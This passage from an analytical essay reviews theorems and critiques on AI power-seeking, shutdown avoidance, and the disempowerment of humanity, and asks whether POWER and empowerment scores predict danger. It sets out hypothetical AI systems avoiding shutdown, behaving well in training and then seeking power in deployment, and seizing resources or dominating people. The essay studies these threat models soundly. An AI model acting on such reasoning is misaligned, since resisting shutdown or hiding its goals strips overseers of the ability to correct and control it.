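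The lounge's score includes the library and the studio because a robot in the lounge can still reach them, but it doesn't reflect that a robot at the entrance has a quicker way there. Turner and colleagues point out that seeking POWER can be a detour. The score measures how well a robot could do on average after entering a room, whereas the robot's choice depends on which door is better for its actual goal, even if the difference is small.

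POWER scores and optimal choices do agree when the options lead to paths that never meet again. If the stairwell door led to its own library and studio, and the lounge door led to the lounge and two different rooms, the side with three places would have the higher POWER score and would also be optimal more often. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. In a building where paths meet again, the rooms' POWER scores would not be enough, and one would have to calculate what is optimal directly.

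### Agents that do not optimise

The agents discussed so far all follow optimal policies, which no real system of any complexity does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this assumption and treats a decision-maker as a procedure with adjustable settings. These might be a reward function or the position of a dial. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single fixed rearrangement turns any settings that make it choose from the first set into settings that make it choose from the second.

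In the Pac-Man example, the ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. If these three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them. A player who picks the highest value chooses death in two of these and survival in four. Players who don't compare values can also usually survive. One who picks an outcome at random survives two times in three. Another obeys a dial with six positions and survives at five of them, because only the first leads to the ghost. Only a player who heads for the ghost at every setting is an exception, because rearranging the settings never changes that choice.

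Turner and Tadepalli also give a lower bound on the size of the majority. Suppose that for every setting that leads to the ghost, there are n rearrangements that lead to survival, and that no two of them ever produce the same new setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to the ghost. The proof is again a matching argument, but it matches each setting that leads to the ghost with n settings that lead to survival instead of one.

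This extension covers far more kinds of agent, but it assumes that the procedure responds to its settings in the right way. Whether a real training process does so is an empirical question. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will also be more retargetable, since people want systems that they can direct to many tasks. But if developers can direct a method to many tasks, they can also direct it to produce agents that shut down on request. The result is about most of the available settings, and developers choose which of them to use.

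A larger set of outcomes doesn't always mean more power. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves. Turner and Tadepalli show that a procedure that takes the move with the highest immediate reward favours the four moves other than "down" by at least four to one. By symmetry, it favours the four moves other than "jump" by the same margin. Avoiding a particular move is power-seeking only if that move closes off later options, as walking into a ghost does.

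Turner also has reservations about the original theorem. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want them to want. He prefers to explain worries about power-seeking with the work on retargetability, which has at least a chance of applying to realistic agents and training. Turner and Tadepalli note a related problem that Turner had raised elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the reward adjusts the network during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained network will pursue reward in new situations. If that is right, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that trained systems will have.

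### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to close this gap. They assume that an agent learns some goal during training, though not necessarily the one its developers rewarded. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal.

In the game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so researchers couldn't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it had learned to reach the coin or the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

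Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a state it has never seen, where it can shut down or do something else. The rewards of unseen states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so swapping them turns one training-compatible goal into another. They swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a place the agent can reach and return to indefinitely. If the agent would have shut down before the swap, it avoids shutdown afterwards. With n such places, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. In a new building with nine suitable rooms, it would avoid shutdown under at least nine goals in ten.

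For a room to be suitable, the agent must be able to collect more than one step's worth of its reward in total, after discounting by γ. A room that the agent can reach on its first move and stay in is suitable for any γ above 0. If the agent arrives on its second move, γ must be above 0.5, and if it arrives on its tenth, γ must be above about 0.825. As γ rises, more rooms are suitable and the majority grows.

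This result comes closer to real systems than a vote over all goals, but it needs several further assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar list most of them themselves and would like to see future work relax them:

- The agent learns a goal, and which training-compatible goal it learns is a matter of chance.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high enough.
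- From the new state, the agent can't reach any state that it saw in training.

The assumption that goals are chosen at random probably matters most. Developers also select systems in other ways, and some of the goals that fit the training may be far easier for a network to learn than others. If avoiding shutdown serves nine goals in ten but networks nearly always learn the tenth, the theorem predicts the wrong behaviour. The count of nine also depends on how the modeller divides up the building, just as POWER depended on whether the model had one garden or ten flower beds.

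Because of the last item on the list, the theorem does not show that training a system to accept being switched off would fail. In the theorem, shutdown is an unseen state, as is every other state the agent could reach. If developers had often let the agent shut down in training, its behaviour there would limit the reward that a fitting goal could give to shutdown, and the swap might produce a goal that no longer fits.

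The set-up also treats shutdown differently from the earlier models. When the robot in the hallway went to Off, it collected Off's reward at every step afterward. In Krakovna and Kramar's proof, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. With γ at 0.9, a single reward of 1 for shutting down is worth as much as a reward of 0.1 per step in the next room, so the agent would be willing to switch off only if the shutdown reward were at least ten times the room's reward per step. That may be a fair model of an agent that values what happens while it is running, but it doesn't fit an agent whose goal is to stay off.

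Defenders can answer that training might do worse than pick a goal at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) sets out such a case. A system with harmful long-term goals would have reason to behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Behaving well would earn it high rewards, which would strengthen the goals that had led it to behave well. Once the system noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly. On this account, the tendency to seek power depends on whether systems develop such long-term goals and can tell training from deployment, not on a count of goals.

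### When nobody knows the goal

Tarsney asks how much anyone can predict without assuming how an agent came by its goals. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and having more power means being able to choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney then considers a "random agent", whose goals come from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, excludes no set of goals, and never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. It always chooses the lottery with the highest expected value. (He is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently advanced agent must behave this way, but adopts the assumption as standard.)

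If one option offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The weaker prediction usually applies to survival, because a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and a surviving agent could probably get the same one by doing nothing.

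Most real choices close some options while opening others, so neither pattern applies. The natural next step, which Turner and colleagues also take in their theorem, is to treat two sets of lotteries as equal if swapping outcomes turns one into the other. Tarsney shows that this allows only a weaker prediction. Suppose one door gives the agent a 1/2 chance of tea, a 1/3 chance of coffee and a 1/6 chance of water. A second door gives it a choice of two lotteries, both with a 1/6 chance of water. The first has a 1/3 chance of tea and a 1/2 chance of coffee, and the second has a 1/6 chance of tea and a 2/3 chance of coffee. Swapping tea and coffee turns the first door's lottery into the first of these two, so the second door offers an equal lottery plus an extra one. But an agent that prefers tea takes the first door and one that prefers coffee takes the second, so a random agent is equally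 likely to take either door, with or without the extra lottery.

Tarsney then proves that any ranking that compares every pair of possible situations will sometimes fail to predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose. One version of his proof uses four outcomes. Suppose a robot will end up in one of four rooms and can influence which one in one of two ways. It can rule out one room, leaving the other three equally likely, or it can have its room drawn at random from six tickets, three for a room of its choice and one for each of the others.

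An easily pleased robot values three of the rooms at 1 and the fourth at 0. Striking off the bad room guarantees it a value of 1, while the tickets give it 5/6 on average. A hard-to-please robot values one room at 1 and the rest at 0. Striking off a bad room gives it 1/3 on average, while the tickets give it 1/2. Neither kind of goal favours any particular room. A robot is likely to choose striking off if most robots are easily pleased, and the tickets if most are hard to please.

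Under a numerical measure such as POWER, one of two situations always scores higher or the two tie, but here the scores would not help predict the robot's choice. With independent uniform goals, both options have an average value of exactly 0.6. As a forecast, this tie would mean that the robot has no strong preference, but both kinds of robot have a clear one. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived from first principles, without reference to how a class of agents gets its goals, will either leave some situations unranked or fail as a prediction.

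He thinks prediction improves when an agent has a real chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Suppose the robot could get a master key and choose its room. The key would be worth 1 to both kinds of robot, despite the differences in what they want. To get the key instead of the tickets, the hard-to-please robot would accept up to a 1 in 2 risk of an outcome worth 0, and the easily pleased robot up to a 1 in 6 risk. Power close to absolute would be worth nearly as much.

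But the easily pleased robot would risk nothing for the key if it could already rule out the bad room, because it could expect a value of 1 without the key. Tarsney makes the same exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, or for whom seeking power is very costly. In the present world, even the most powerful people control only part of what happens, and pursuing power rules out a quiet private life. If future agents live in a similar world, he adds, knowing that power is useful may not help much in predicting what they will do. His argument is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could take over nearly everything, and much less useful for the weaker systems that would probably come first.

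Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly selected desires but reaches a narrower list of tendencies. He finds that rational agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their own desires. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, summarises the third bias as one towards keeping options open. The list doesn't include power itself. The second bias is open to dispute, since Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

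Gallow distinguishes keeping options open from seeking power. Disempowering people could remove some of an agent's options, for instance by leaving fewer other agents to interact with. And an agent that prefers to keep an option open need not do everything it can to protect it, just as a person may decline to sell a house without hiring guards for it.

### From useful to catastrophic

The arguments so far concern whether power is useful and whether agents will go after it. Warnings of catastrophe need more. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

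- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The first claim has the best support, since the permutation theorem and Tarsney's results on wider ranges of lotteries both back some version of it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the claim needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, such as whether making success more likely is enough. Gallow worries that the claim may be true by definition, because the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up is bound to be useful. Tarsney replies that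 even the simplest results have a substantive implication, which is that an agent may take risks to gain power. Gallow's worry doesn't apply to POWER, because the example of the building with the lounge shows that an option with a higher score can be the wrong choice for most goals.

Thorstad objects to the step from the first claim to the second because agents have many goals at once. He would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A defender can reply that this only shows how much depends on scruples, which nobody can assume an AI system has. Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power, but suggests that an agent we know nothing about is just as likely to be attracted to power, and might still choose it more often than not. This reply doesn't apply to a developer who has learned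 something about a system by training it and watching it work.

Thorstad makes the same objection to the voting argument. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements under which he would commit a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. In his view, what an agent would do with rearranged values is little evidence of how it will behave, or even of how lucky we are that it behaves well.

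This seems right as a criticism of reading the vote as a forecast, but it is a weaker objection to Krakovna and Kramar, who rearrange only the rewards that training has left open. Thorstad's aversion to robbery comes from an upbringing that covered many similar situations, while the agents in their theorem face a situation unlike any they have met. The dispute is then about generalisation. Thorstad expects broadly trained systems to misgeneralise less as they become more capable, much as people do. He notes that the known failures mostly involve simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have opened chests. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that nothing in training bears on the new situation.

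Thorstad's "Dreamland" objects to the counting itself. Suppose the designers of the hallway replace Off with a dormitory of ten connected rooms, which the robot can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If each goal places a single reward in one of the dormitory rooms, the workshop or the garden, ten of the twelve possible goals now favour the left door. If the theorem predicts behaviour, the designers have solved the shutdown problem just by adding rooms. If it instead seems obvious that a sophisticated robot would treat ten identical rooms like one, then the number of states on each side was never a good guide to what it would do.

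The best reply is probably to accept the second possibility and argue that the dormitory is unlike the world outside it. Hardly any goals would distinguish between ten rooms for counting sheep, but many would distinguish between the states of a city or a laboratory. That is plausible, and it would restore the tendency to avoid the dormitory. But the argument then depends on a claim about which differences matter for real agents' goals, and no theorem discussed here establishes such a claim.

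The third claim is the hardest to establish. Thorstad says that the theorems show only that agents tend to avoid shutdown or keep options open, and neither amounts to pursuing control over humanity. An agent with more POWER is in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to save whales or drink green tea. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that this leads to taking resources from everyone else.

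Defenders have two replies that don't depend on conjecture. First, Tarsney argues that an agent that is hard to please and has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power would accept large risks to get it, even if its goal doesn't mention domination. The second reply draws on a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which Thorstad discusses in his 2024 paper. In the model, an agent moves resources between separate regions of the universe to get the highest total value. It prefers to drain a region it doesn't care about if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. Thorstad answers that the model shows what an indifferent agent would do, but not whether a superintelligent agent would be indifferent to people.

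Thorstad points to how well language models already understand morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence against the idea that a superhuman system would take instructions absurdly literally. But it is weak evidence about what the system would do with real power, since a system can state a reason correctly without acting on it. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and asks those who predict catastrophe to argue that the motivation will be missing.

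How much evidence a prediction needs depends on what it is for. Thorstad wants a strong argument before anyone accepts so strong a claim. Tarsney points out that for someone worried about catastrophe, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent had power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough reason for concern. He most wants to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and it would lose a lot by failing. Answering that would require well-founded estimates of which goals training produces and what the agent would risk by acting on them.

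## Does a high score mean that an agent is dangerous?

Suppose an agent already holds a high-scoring position, however it got there. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks what else must be true for a gain in power for AI systems to become a loss of power for people. The answer depends on whether the agent has "power-to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, or "power-over", the ability to get someone to do what they otherwise wouldn't. POWER and empowerment both measure power-to.

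The instrumental convergence thesis is about power-to, which can grow on all sides at once. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. Power that AI systems gain therefore need not come from us. Bales shows that the argument that one side's gain is always another's loss switches between the two meanings of power. There is always a loser when one person has illegitimate power over another, but this doesn't carry over to power-to.

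A small example with two agents shows the same thing in numbers. A robot can settle for good in a workshop or a garden, and the woman next door can settle in her house or her shed. Each cares only about where it ends up itself. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, two resting places give a POWER of about 2/3 and three give about 3/4. The robot can gain a third place in several ways:

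| What happens | Robot's POWER | Neighbour's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| The robot builds a greenhouse that only it can enter | 2/3 → 3/4 | stays at 2/3 |
| The robot builds a greenhouse with a door on each side of the fence | 2/3 → 3/4 | 2/3 → 3/4 |
| The robot takes over the neighbour's greenhouse and changes the lock | 2/3 → 3/4 | 3/4 → 2/3 |

The robot's score is the same in every row. We can detect the neighbour's loss in the last row only by calculating her score too, which the formula for the robot's POWER doesn't require. Turner and colleagues leave open when seeking POWER causes others such a loss.

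### Two waterworks

The score also doesn't distinguish a kind agent from a cruel one. Say two identical towns each have a machine that runs the water supply, and each machine can leave the supply permanently clean or permanently foul. One machine's goal is clean water, and the other's is foul water. Under the same assumptions as before, both have a POWER of 2/3 and one bit of empowerment because, as with the robots in the hallway, the calculations don't use a machine's actual goal.

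Making each machine's real goal the only one in the distribution doesn't fix this, because the two scores are still equal. If each machine gets a reward of 1 per step for its goal condition and 0 for the other, both scores rise to 1, since each machine is now certain to achieve its goal. The scores don't reflect what the residents want, so that information would have to come from somewhere else.

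The missing information is easier to see in a formula for expected harm:

expected harm = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome under the agent's actual policy × harm to people in that outcome]

POWER doesn't give the probabilities, which depend on the agent's goal and how competently it pursues it, or the harms, which depend on who is affected and what they could lose.

An agent can also cause harm without being hostile. A machine might divert the town's water to cool its own processors without wishing anyone ill. Thorstad suggests two ways an agent's values could be bad enough to matter here. It might give some kinds of human disempowerment far less negative weight than it should, or value some other goal so highly that success would outweigh the harm of disempowering people. He thinks ordinary, slight misalignment is a long way from either. A power score doesn't distinguish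 between these cases.

An agent with a helpful goal can still leave someone worse off. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports that, in simulated grid worlds, an assistant trained to raise one person's empowerment can significantly reduce another person's influence over the environment.

### When one agent's gain costs another

Turner argues that the danger from power-seeking depends on the structure of the environment as well as on the agent. He imagines a universe in two halves that can't affect each other. People live in one half, and an AI that somebody gave the wrong goal before the halves separated is in the other. The AI could take control of everything on its side, and its POWER could be enormous. But if it chooses its actions by what they cause, it would have no reason to attack people or take power from them, since neither side could affect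 the other. It might still do damage in its own half, so the problem of giving it the right goal remains.

In our universe, people and AI systems use the same electricity, land and computers, so an agent that takes more of them can leave less for others. Turner and colleagues mention Marvin Minsky's example of a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The machine turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources, even though it isn't hostile to people.

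Turner's "catastrophic convergence conjecture" generalises from such cases. The conjecture is roughly that if an agent's goal doesn't match what people want, the best way to pursue it will tend to be catastrophic, because taking power helps achieve it. Turner counts an event as a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. The conjecture follows from two further claims. One is that people can still expect to achieve much of what they value as long as they keep control over the future. The other is that, realistically, an agent has reason to take control from people only to gain power for its own goal.

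Two agents can conflict even when their goals match. If each wants as much power as possible for itself, their rewards have the same form, but each wants to be in charge and could do more if the other were gone. If most goals need resources, agents with less extreme goals will face the same problem.

Turner allows for exceptions. An agent that wants only to do nothing is harmless even though it doesn't share our goals, and an AI that mismanaged a power grid could trigger a nuclear war without seeking power. He also leaves aside the wider effects of many people deploying such systems. Bales mentions one such possibility, that AI spreads into so many areas that people can no longer understand the world well enough to shape it. People would then lose a serious amount of power even though no agent had tried to take it.

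The conjecture is still more an intuition than a result. Stavrianos, who worked on a formal version with Turner as his mentor, writes that it wasn't clear how to formalise the idea that most sufficiently advanced agents would fight over resources. I would therefore hesitate to rely on it much, but the case of the divided universe doesn't depend on it. That case is enough to show that we can't infer what happens to other people from a score for the agent alone, however high.

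Simulations also suggest that an agent's circumstances matter. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) connected two simulated agents with a tendon, so that each one's movements disturbed the other. Each agent acted to maximise its own empowerment and treated the other's actions as noise. A dominance hierarchy formed when one agent was stronger, but the two cooperated when their strengths were comparable. The agents had the same kind of objective in both cases, so an observer could not have predicted the outcome from that alone.

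### A maze with two occupants

A more direct test is to calculate POWER for a human and an AI in the same environment and see whether one goes up as the other goes down. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) does this in a small maze with 31 open cells. Each agent can be in any cell, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 joint states.

The human first learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions in a world where no AI is optimising anything. The researchers then freeze those policies and let the AI, with random reward functions of its own, learn the best response to each one. They freeze the policies on the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behaviour would barely change in the meantime. The AI's POWER is how well it does on average from a given state, and the human's is how well the frozen policies do with the AI present.

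In the main experiments the two agents' goals are statistically unrelated, so one might expect their POWER scores to be unrelated too. They turn out to be negatively correlated:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that the two scores always moved in opposite directions along a straight line, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. In the first of these settings, the human has a POWER of 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor next to it and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction, where the AI has more places to go. When the agents are not allowed to share a cell, the order reverses, to 0.640 and 0.651, because the AI in the corridor blocks the human's way. Both agents then do worse when they are next to each other, so they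 share an interest in keeping apart, which weakens the correlation.

The same rule has the opposite effect on far-sighted agents. One corridor in the maze is a dead end, and an AI in the right position can trap the human there. The AI's POWER is highest in exactly the states where it has this option, and the human's POWER there is low, so in this case a high score for the AI does go with danger to the human. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that evidence of the option appeared rather abruptly somewhere above a γ of 0.9, although they describe this as anecdotal.

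Harris calls the results of the series direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, and reports that agents become competitive on average, "at least, in the settings we looked at". That qualification matters because the results are calculations about ideal agents in a model, and a few features of the model make conflict more likely.

The most important assumption is that each random goal gives a separate reward to every pair of positions. A human might get 0.9 for standing at the exit while the AI is in the far corner, and 0.1 for standing in the same spot while the AI is at a junction. So the human nearly always cares where the AI is, and the AI can lower the human's reward just by moving. If each agent cared only about its own position and they could share cells, neither could affect the other, and the correlation over the 961 states would be exactly zero. The assumption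 isn't absurd, since people do care about more than where they are standing, but it creates much of the conflict that the experiment finds.

The frozen policies probably also make the human look more helpless than a real person would be. The human in the model carries on as if nobody had built the robot, whereas a real person who saw it coming to block the corridor might leave.

The correlations are also moderate. Squaring −0.45 gives about 0.20, so a straight-line prediction from the AI's score would account for about a fifth of the variation in the human's score. With far-sighted agents that can share cells, it would account for only a tenth. The calculation weights every joint state equally, including states the agents would rarely visit.

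An earlier experiment in the series, on a grid of nine cells, varied how closely the two agents' goals matched. With unrelated goals, the correlation between their POWER scores was about −0.5. With identical goals it was exactly 1, so the states that were best for the AI were also best for the human. The correlation between the scores changed from negative to positive when the correlation between the goals was around 0.2, though this figure depends on how one mixes matching and unrelated goals. We therefore can't tell from the AI's POWER score alone whether its being in the middle of the grid is good or bad for the human.

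### Three ways to be disempowered

Even if an AI's gain does cost people some power, the loss could be anything from an annoyance to the end of civilisation as we know it. Bales separates three kinds of loss:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections.
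- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Power over people doesn't have to be domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their good. An AI that paid people to work for it would be a harder case. On one view, it would dominate them unless it used its power for their benefit. On another, it would not dominate them as long as they benefited, even if that wasn't its aim.

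Bales gives two reasons why an AI might want power over people. It might want their labour, or it might want to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. Both reasons apply only within a certain range of ability. A weak system can't control anyone, while a very strong one might have little use for human workers and little to fear from human anger. Trade could also be safer for the AI than conquest, since people might retaliate, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

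An AI can incapacitate people without trying to control them if it takes the resources they live on. How likely this is depends on how many resources the agent needs to achieve its goal. A trading system that has to give advice on one stock within the next minute needs very little, while a system that has to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, could always use more. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will come to have goals of the second kind.

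Disenfranchisement might leave daily life comfortable. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humanity could flourish on Earth, but it would have no say in most of what happened afterwards.

Bales mostly sets aside the question of which losses of human power would be catastrophic, and he points out that some might even be welcome, as when a cruel dictator loses control of a society. Global incapacitation seems the clearest case of catastrophe, because billions of people would lose what they need to live decent lives. Permanent disenfranchisement is harder to judge. It would remove a safeguard against extinction, since people who want humanity to continue now make many important decisions. But how bad it was would depend on what the AI systems did with their control, and on how much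 one thinks it matters that humans decide. The argument for catastrophe that Thorstad examines therefore has separate premises for the disempowerment of humanity and for its being an existential catastrophe, and some philosophers accept the first but reject the second.

Domination is the kind of danger that a power score fits best. Some philosophers hold that one party can dominate another by being able to interfere with it at will, even if it never does so. On that view, the benevolent machine at the waterworks might already dominate the town if nobody could hold it to account. A high score would then come close to measuring a wrong rather than predicting one. But the score would still have to measure power over people, which a robot with a private greenhouse doesn't have.

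### Capacity as a warning sign

A high score is still useful. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument for catastrophic risk that depends on AI systems obtaining power as well as seeking it. A system with little power can't do much harm by itself, whatever it wants. If we could keep every system too weak to threaten people, we wouldn't have to determine what each one wants.

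Capacity may also be easier to check than intention. One can often list the accounts a system can use, the machines it can operate and the doors it can open. As for its goals, even Thorstad grants that advanced systems are complex and difficult to interpret, and that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

Even if an inspector could establish that the waterworks machine's goal was clean water, the town would still have reason to worry about how much the machine could do. Its operators might later retrain it, or its original training might lead it to act badly in some situations. Somebody might steal it, or the people in charge might use it against the residents. Bales notes that a group of humans could use AI systems to seize power. In that case, the AI's capabilities would matter a great deal, while its own intentions might hardly matter.

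This is a strong argument for looking closely at powerful systems, but a much weaker argument that any given one is dangerous. Suppose a regulator is responsible for 1,000 systems, of which 10 would do serious harm if they were in a position to. All 10 have high scores, but so do 490 of the harmless ones, because people give useful systems a lot of access. A system with a high score then has a 10 in 500, or 2%, chance of being one of the dangerous ones, up from 1% before anyone looked at the score. If only 90 of the harmless systems had high scores, the chance would be 10%.

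A high score is some evidence of danger, but the evidence is weaker if high scores are also common among harmless systems. A 2% chance of serious harm could easily justify an inspection, but not telling the public that the system is dangerous. The inspectors would still have to find out what the system was trained to do, who could redirect it, and whose options shrink when the system's options expand.

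The defence also assumes that the score measures the capacity to cause harm, which POWER doesn't quite do. A warehouse robot that can park at any of 99 shelves has a POWER of about 0.99 when γ is close to 1, while the machine that can poison a town's water has 0.67. If the regulator had time to inspect only the system with the higher score, it would inspect the robot and not the machine.

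## Does a low score mean that an agent is safe?

A low POWER or empowerment score may not mean that an agent is safe, even though an agent that can do very little seems unable to do much harm. Both measures reflect how many different things an agent can bring about, and just one of those things may be enough to cause harm.

### One option is enough

The warehouse robot that can park at any of 99 shelves has a POWER of 99/100, or 0.9900, if rewards are independent and uniform and γ is close to 1. Suppose someone now stores a tank of chlorine within its reach. If the robot drives into the tank and stays there, the gas kills everyone in the building. The tank adds one end state, so POWER rises to 100/101, or 0.9901. (This sum and the other small ones below are illustrations worked out from the formulas, not published results.)

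Adding a shelf instead of the tank would have raised the score by the same amount. If the manager had also removed 50 shelves to make room for the tank, the robot would have 50 end states left, and its POWER would have fallen to 0.98 even though it could now kill people. Empowerment is no better at measuring this danger. If the robot can reach every end state with certainty, the tank raises its empowerment by about 0.014 bits (log₂ 100 − log₂ 99).

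An agent can also do harm when it has no options left. If the robot is stuck against the tank with the valve open, only one outcome remains, so its POWER is 1/2 and its empowerment is zero. A robot switched off in a cupboard gets the same scores. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe a similar tie in a simulated maze. The agent goes left or right, finds either cheese or an electric shock, and then gets more of the same whatever it does. Its empowerment is 0 bits whether it found the cheese or the shock.

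A score can fall because the harm has already happened. A machine that uses up its options carrying out an attack scores lowest when the attack is over, so an alarm triggered only by a rising score would not go off.

### What the agent has yet to learn

Some agents score low because they don't know what they could do. Turner and colleagues point out that any given person would pick the winning lottery ticket under some policy, yet it seems wrong to say they have the power to win the lottery. Their version of POWER for agents of limited competence avoids this problem by using the best policy the agent knows.

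Their example works like a building where a corridor leads to two halls. In the left hall, half of the agent's possible actions lead to one room and half to another. In the right hall, nearly all of them lead to a third room, but only one leads to a fourth and only one to a fifth. The number of possible actions has about ten billion digits, so an agent that acts at random will soon find the first three rooms and almost certainly never find the other two.

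With uniform rewards, and an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, its POWER in the corridor depends on what it has learned:

| What the agent knows | Rooms it can choose between | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | none | 1/2 |
| The easy routes | 3 | 3/4 |
| Every route | 5 | 5/6 |

The building is the same in every row. If the chlorine is in the fifth room, an inspector's measurement of 3/4 is correct for what the agent can do that day, but it will no longer be correct a month later if somebody has since told the agent which action opens the door.

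Learning also changes which position has the higher POWER. An agent that knows only the easy routes has a POWER of 2/3 in the left hall and 1/2 in the right hall. Once it knows every route, its POWER is still 2/3 in the left hall but rises to 3/4 in the right. A supervisor who kept the half-trained agent in the right hall because its score was lower there would be keeping it where it could do more once it had learned the remaining routes.

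Averaging over goals can also hide a narrow skill. Suppose an agent has learned only the way to the fifth room and goes there whatever its reward function is. It can reach the chlorine every time, but its average reward is 1/2, the same as that of an agent that acts at random.

Empowerment has a similar problem, and Wilson and colleagues separate several versions of it. Objective empowerment uses the true effects of an agent's actions, while subjective empowerment uses the effects the agent believes they have. In their maze, the agent can go left, go right, or go to a cue that shows which side the cheese is on. Before the agent has seen the cue, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action, leaving two distinct actions and a one-step empowerment of 1 bit. Learning where the cheese is gives all three actions different and predictable results, which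 raises empowerment to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The objective and subjective scores are equal here because the researchers gave the agent accurate beliefs about how the maze works.

Subjective and objective empowerment differ when an agent's beliefs are wrong. If a machine wrongly believes that a valve is disconnected, the valve adds nothing to its subjective empowerment, but the machine could still flood a street by turning it. Objective empowerment includes the valve but doesn't show whether the machine knows what the valve does. It also requires the true probabilities, which Wilson and colleagues say researchers typically lack in large, complex environments.

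Ideally, we would measure what an agent can actually do, given its beliefs and preferences. Wilson and colleagues call this "true empowerment" but acknowledge that they have no operational definition of it. They also describe "actual empowerment", which counts only the choices that an agent's preferences leave open. A footballer in front of an open goal could kick the ball anywhere but will only shoot, so the player's actual empowerment is small. An agent that loves cheese always has zero actual empowerment because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese. By the same reasoning, a machine determined to contaminate a town's water would also have zero actual empowerment.

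Wilson and colleagues nevertheless propose using an agent's empowerment to choose controls for it. Agents with zero empowerment would need physical constraints, and agents near the maximum would need something that shapes their preferences. The maze has no controls, so it can't test this proposal, but it does show how quickly a classification could go out of date. One visit to the cue moves the agent from the middle category to the top one.

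### What the model leaves out

Even a perfectly informed agent gets the wrong score if the modeller's map is wrong. Suppose a modeller describes a storeroom as a sealed space where a robot can only stand still, which gives a POWER of 1/2. But a hatch behind some boxes leads to nine other rooms, so the correct score is 10/11. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

Empowerment can leave out an agent's effects even when the model of the environment is complete, because it counts only effects the agent can sense. If a factory controller has no sensors in a river, its ability to poison the river adds nothing to its empowerment, even though the poison would endanger people downstream.

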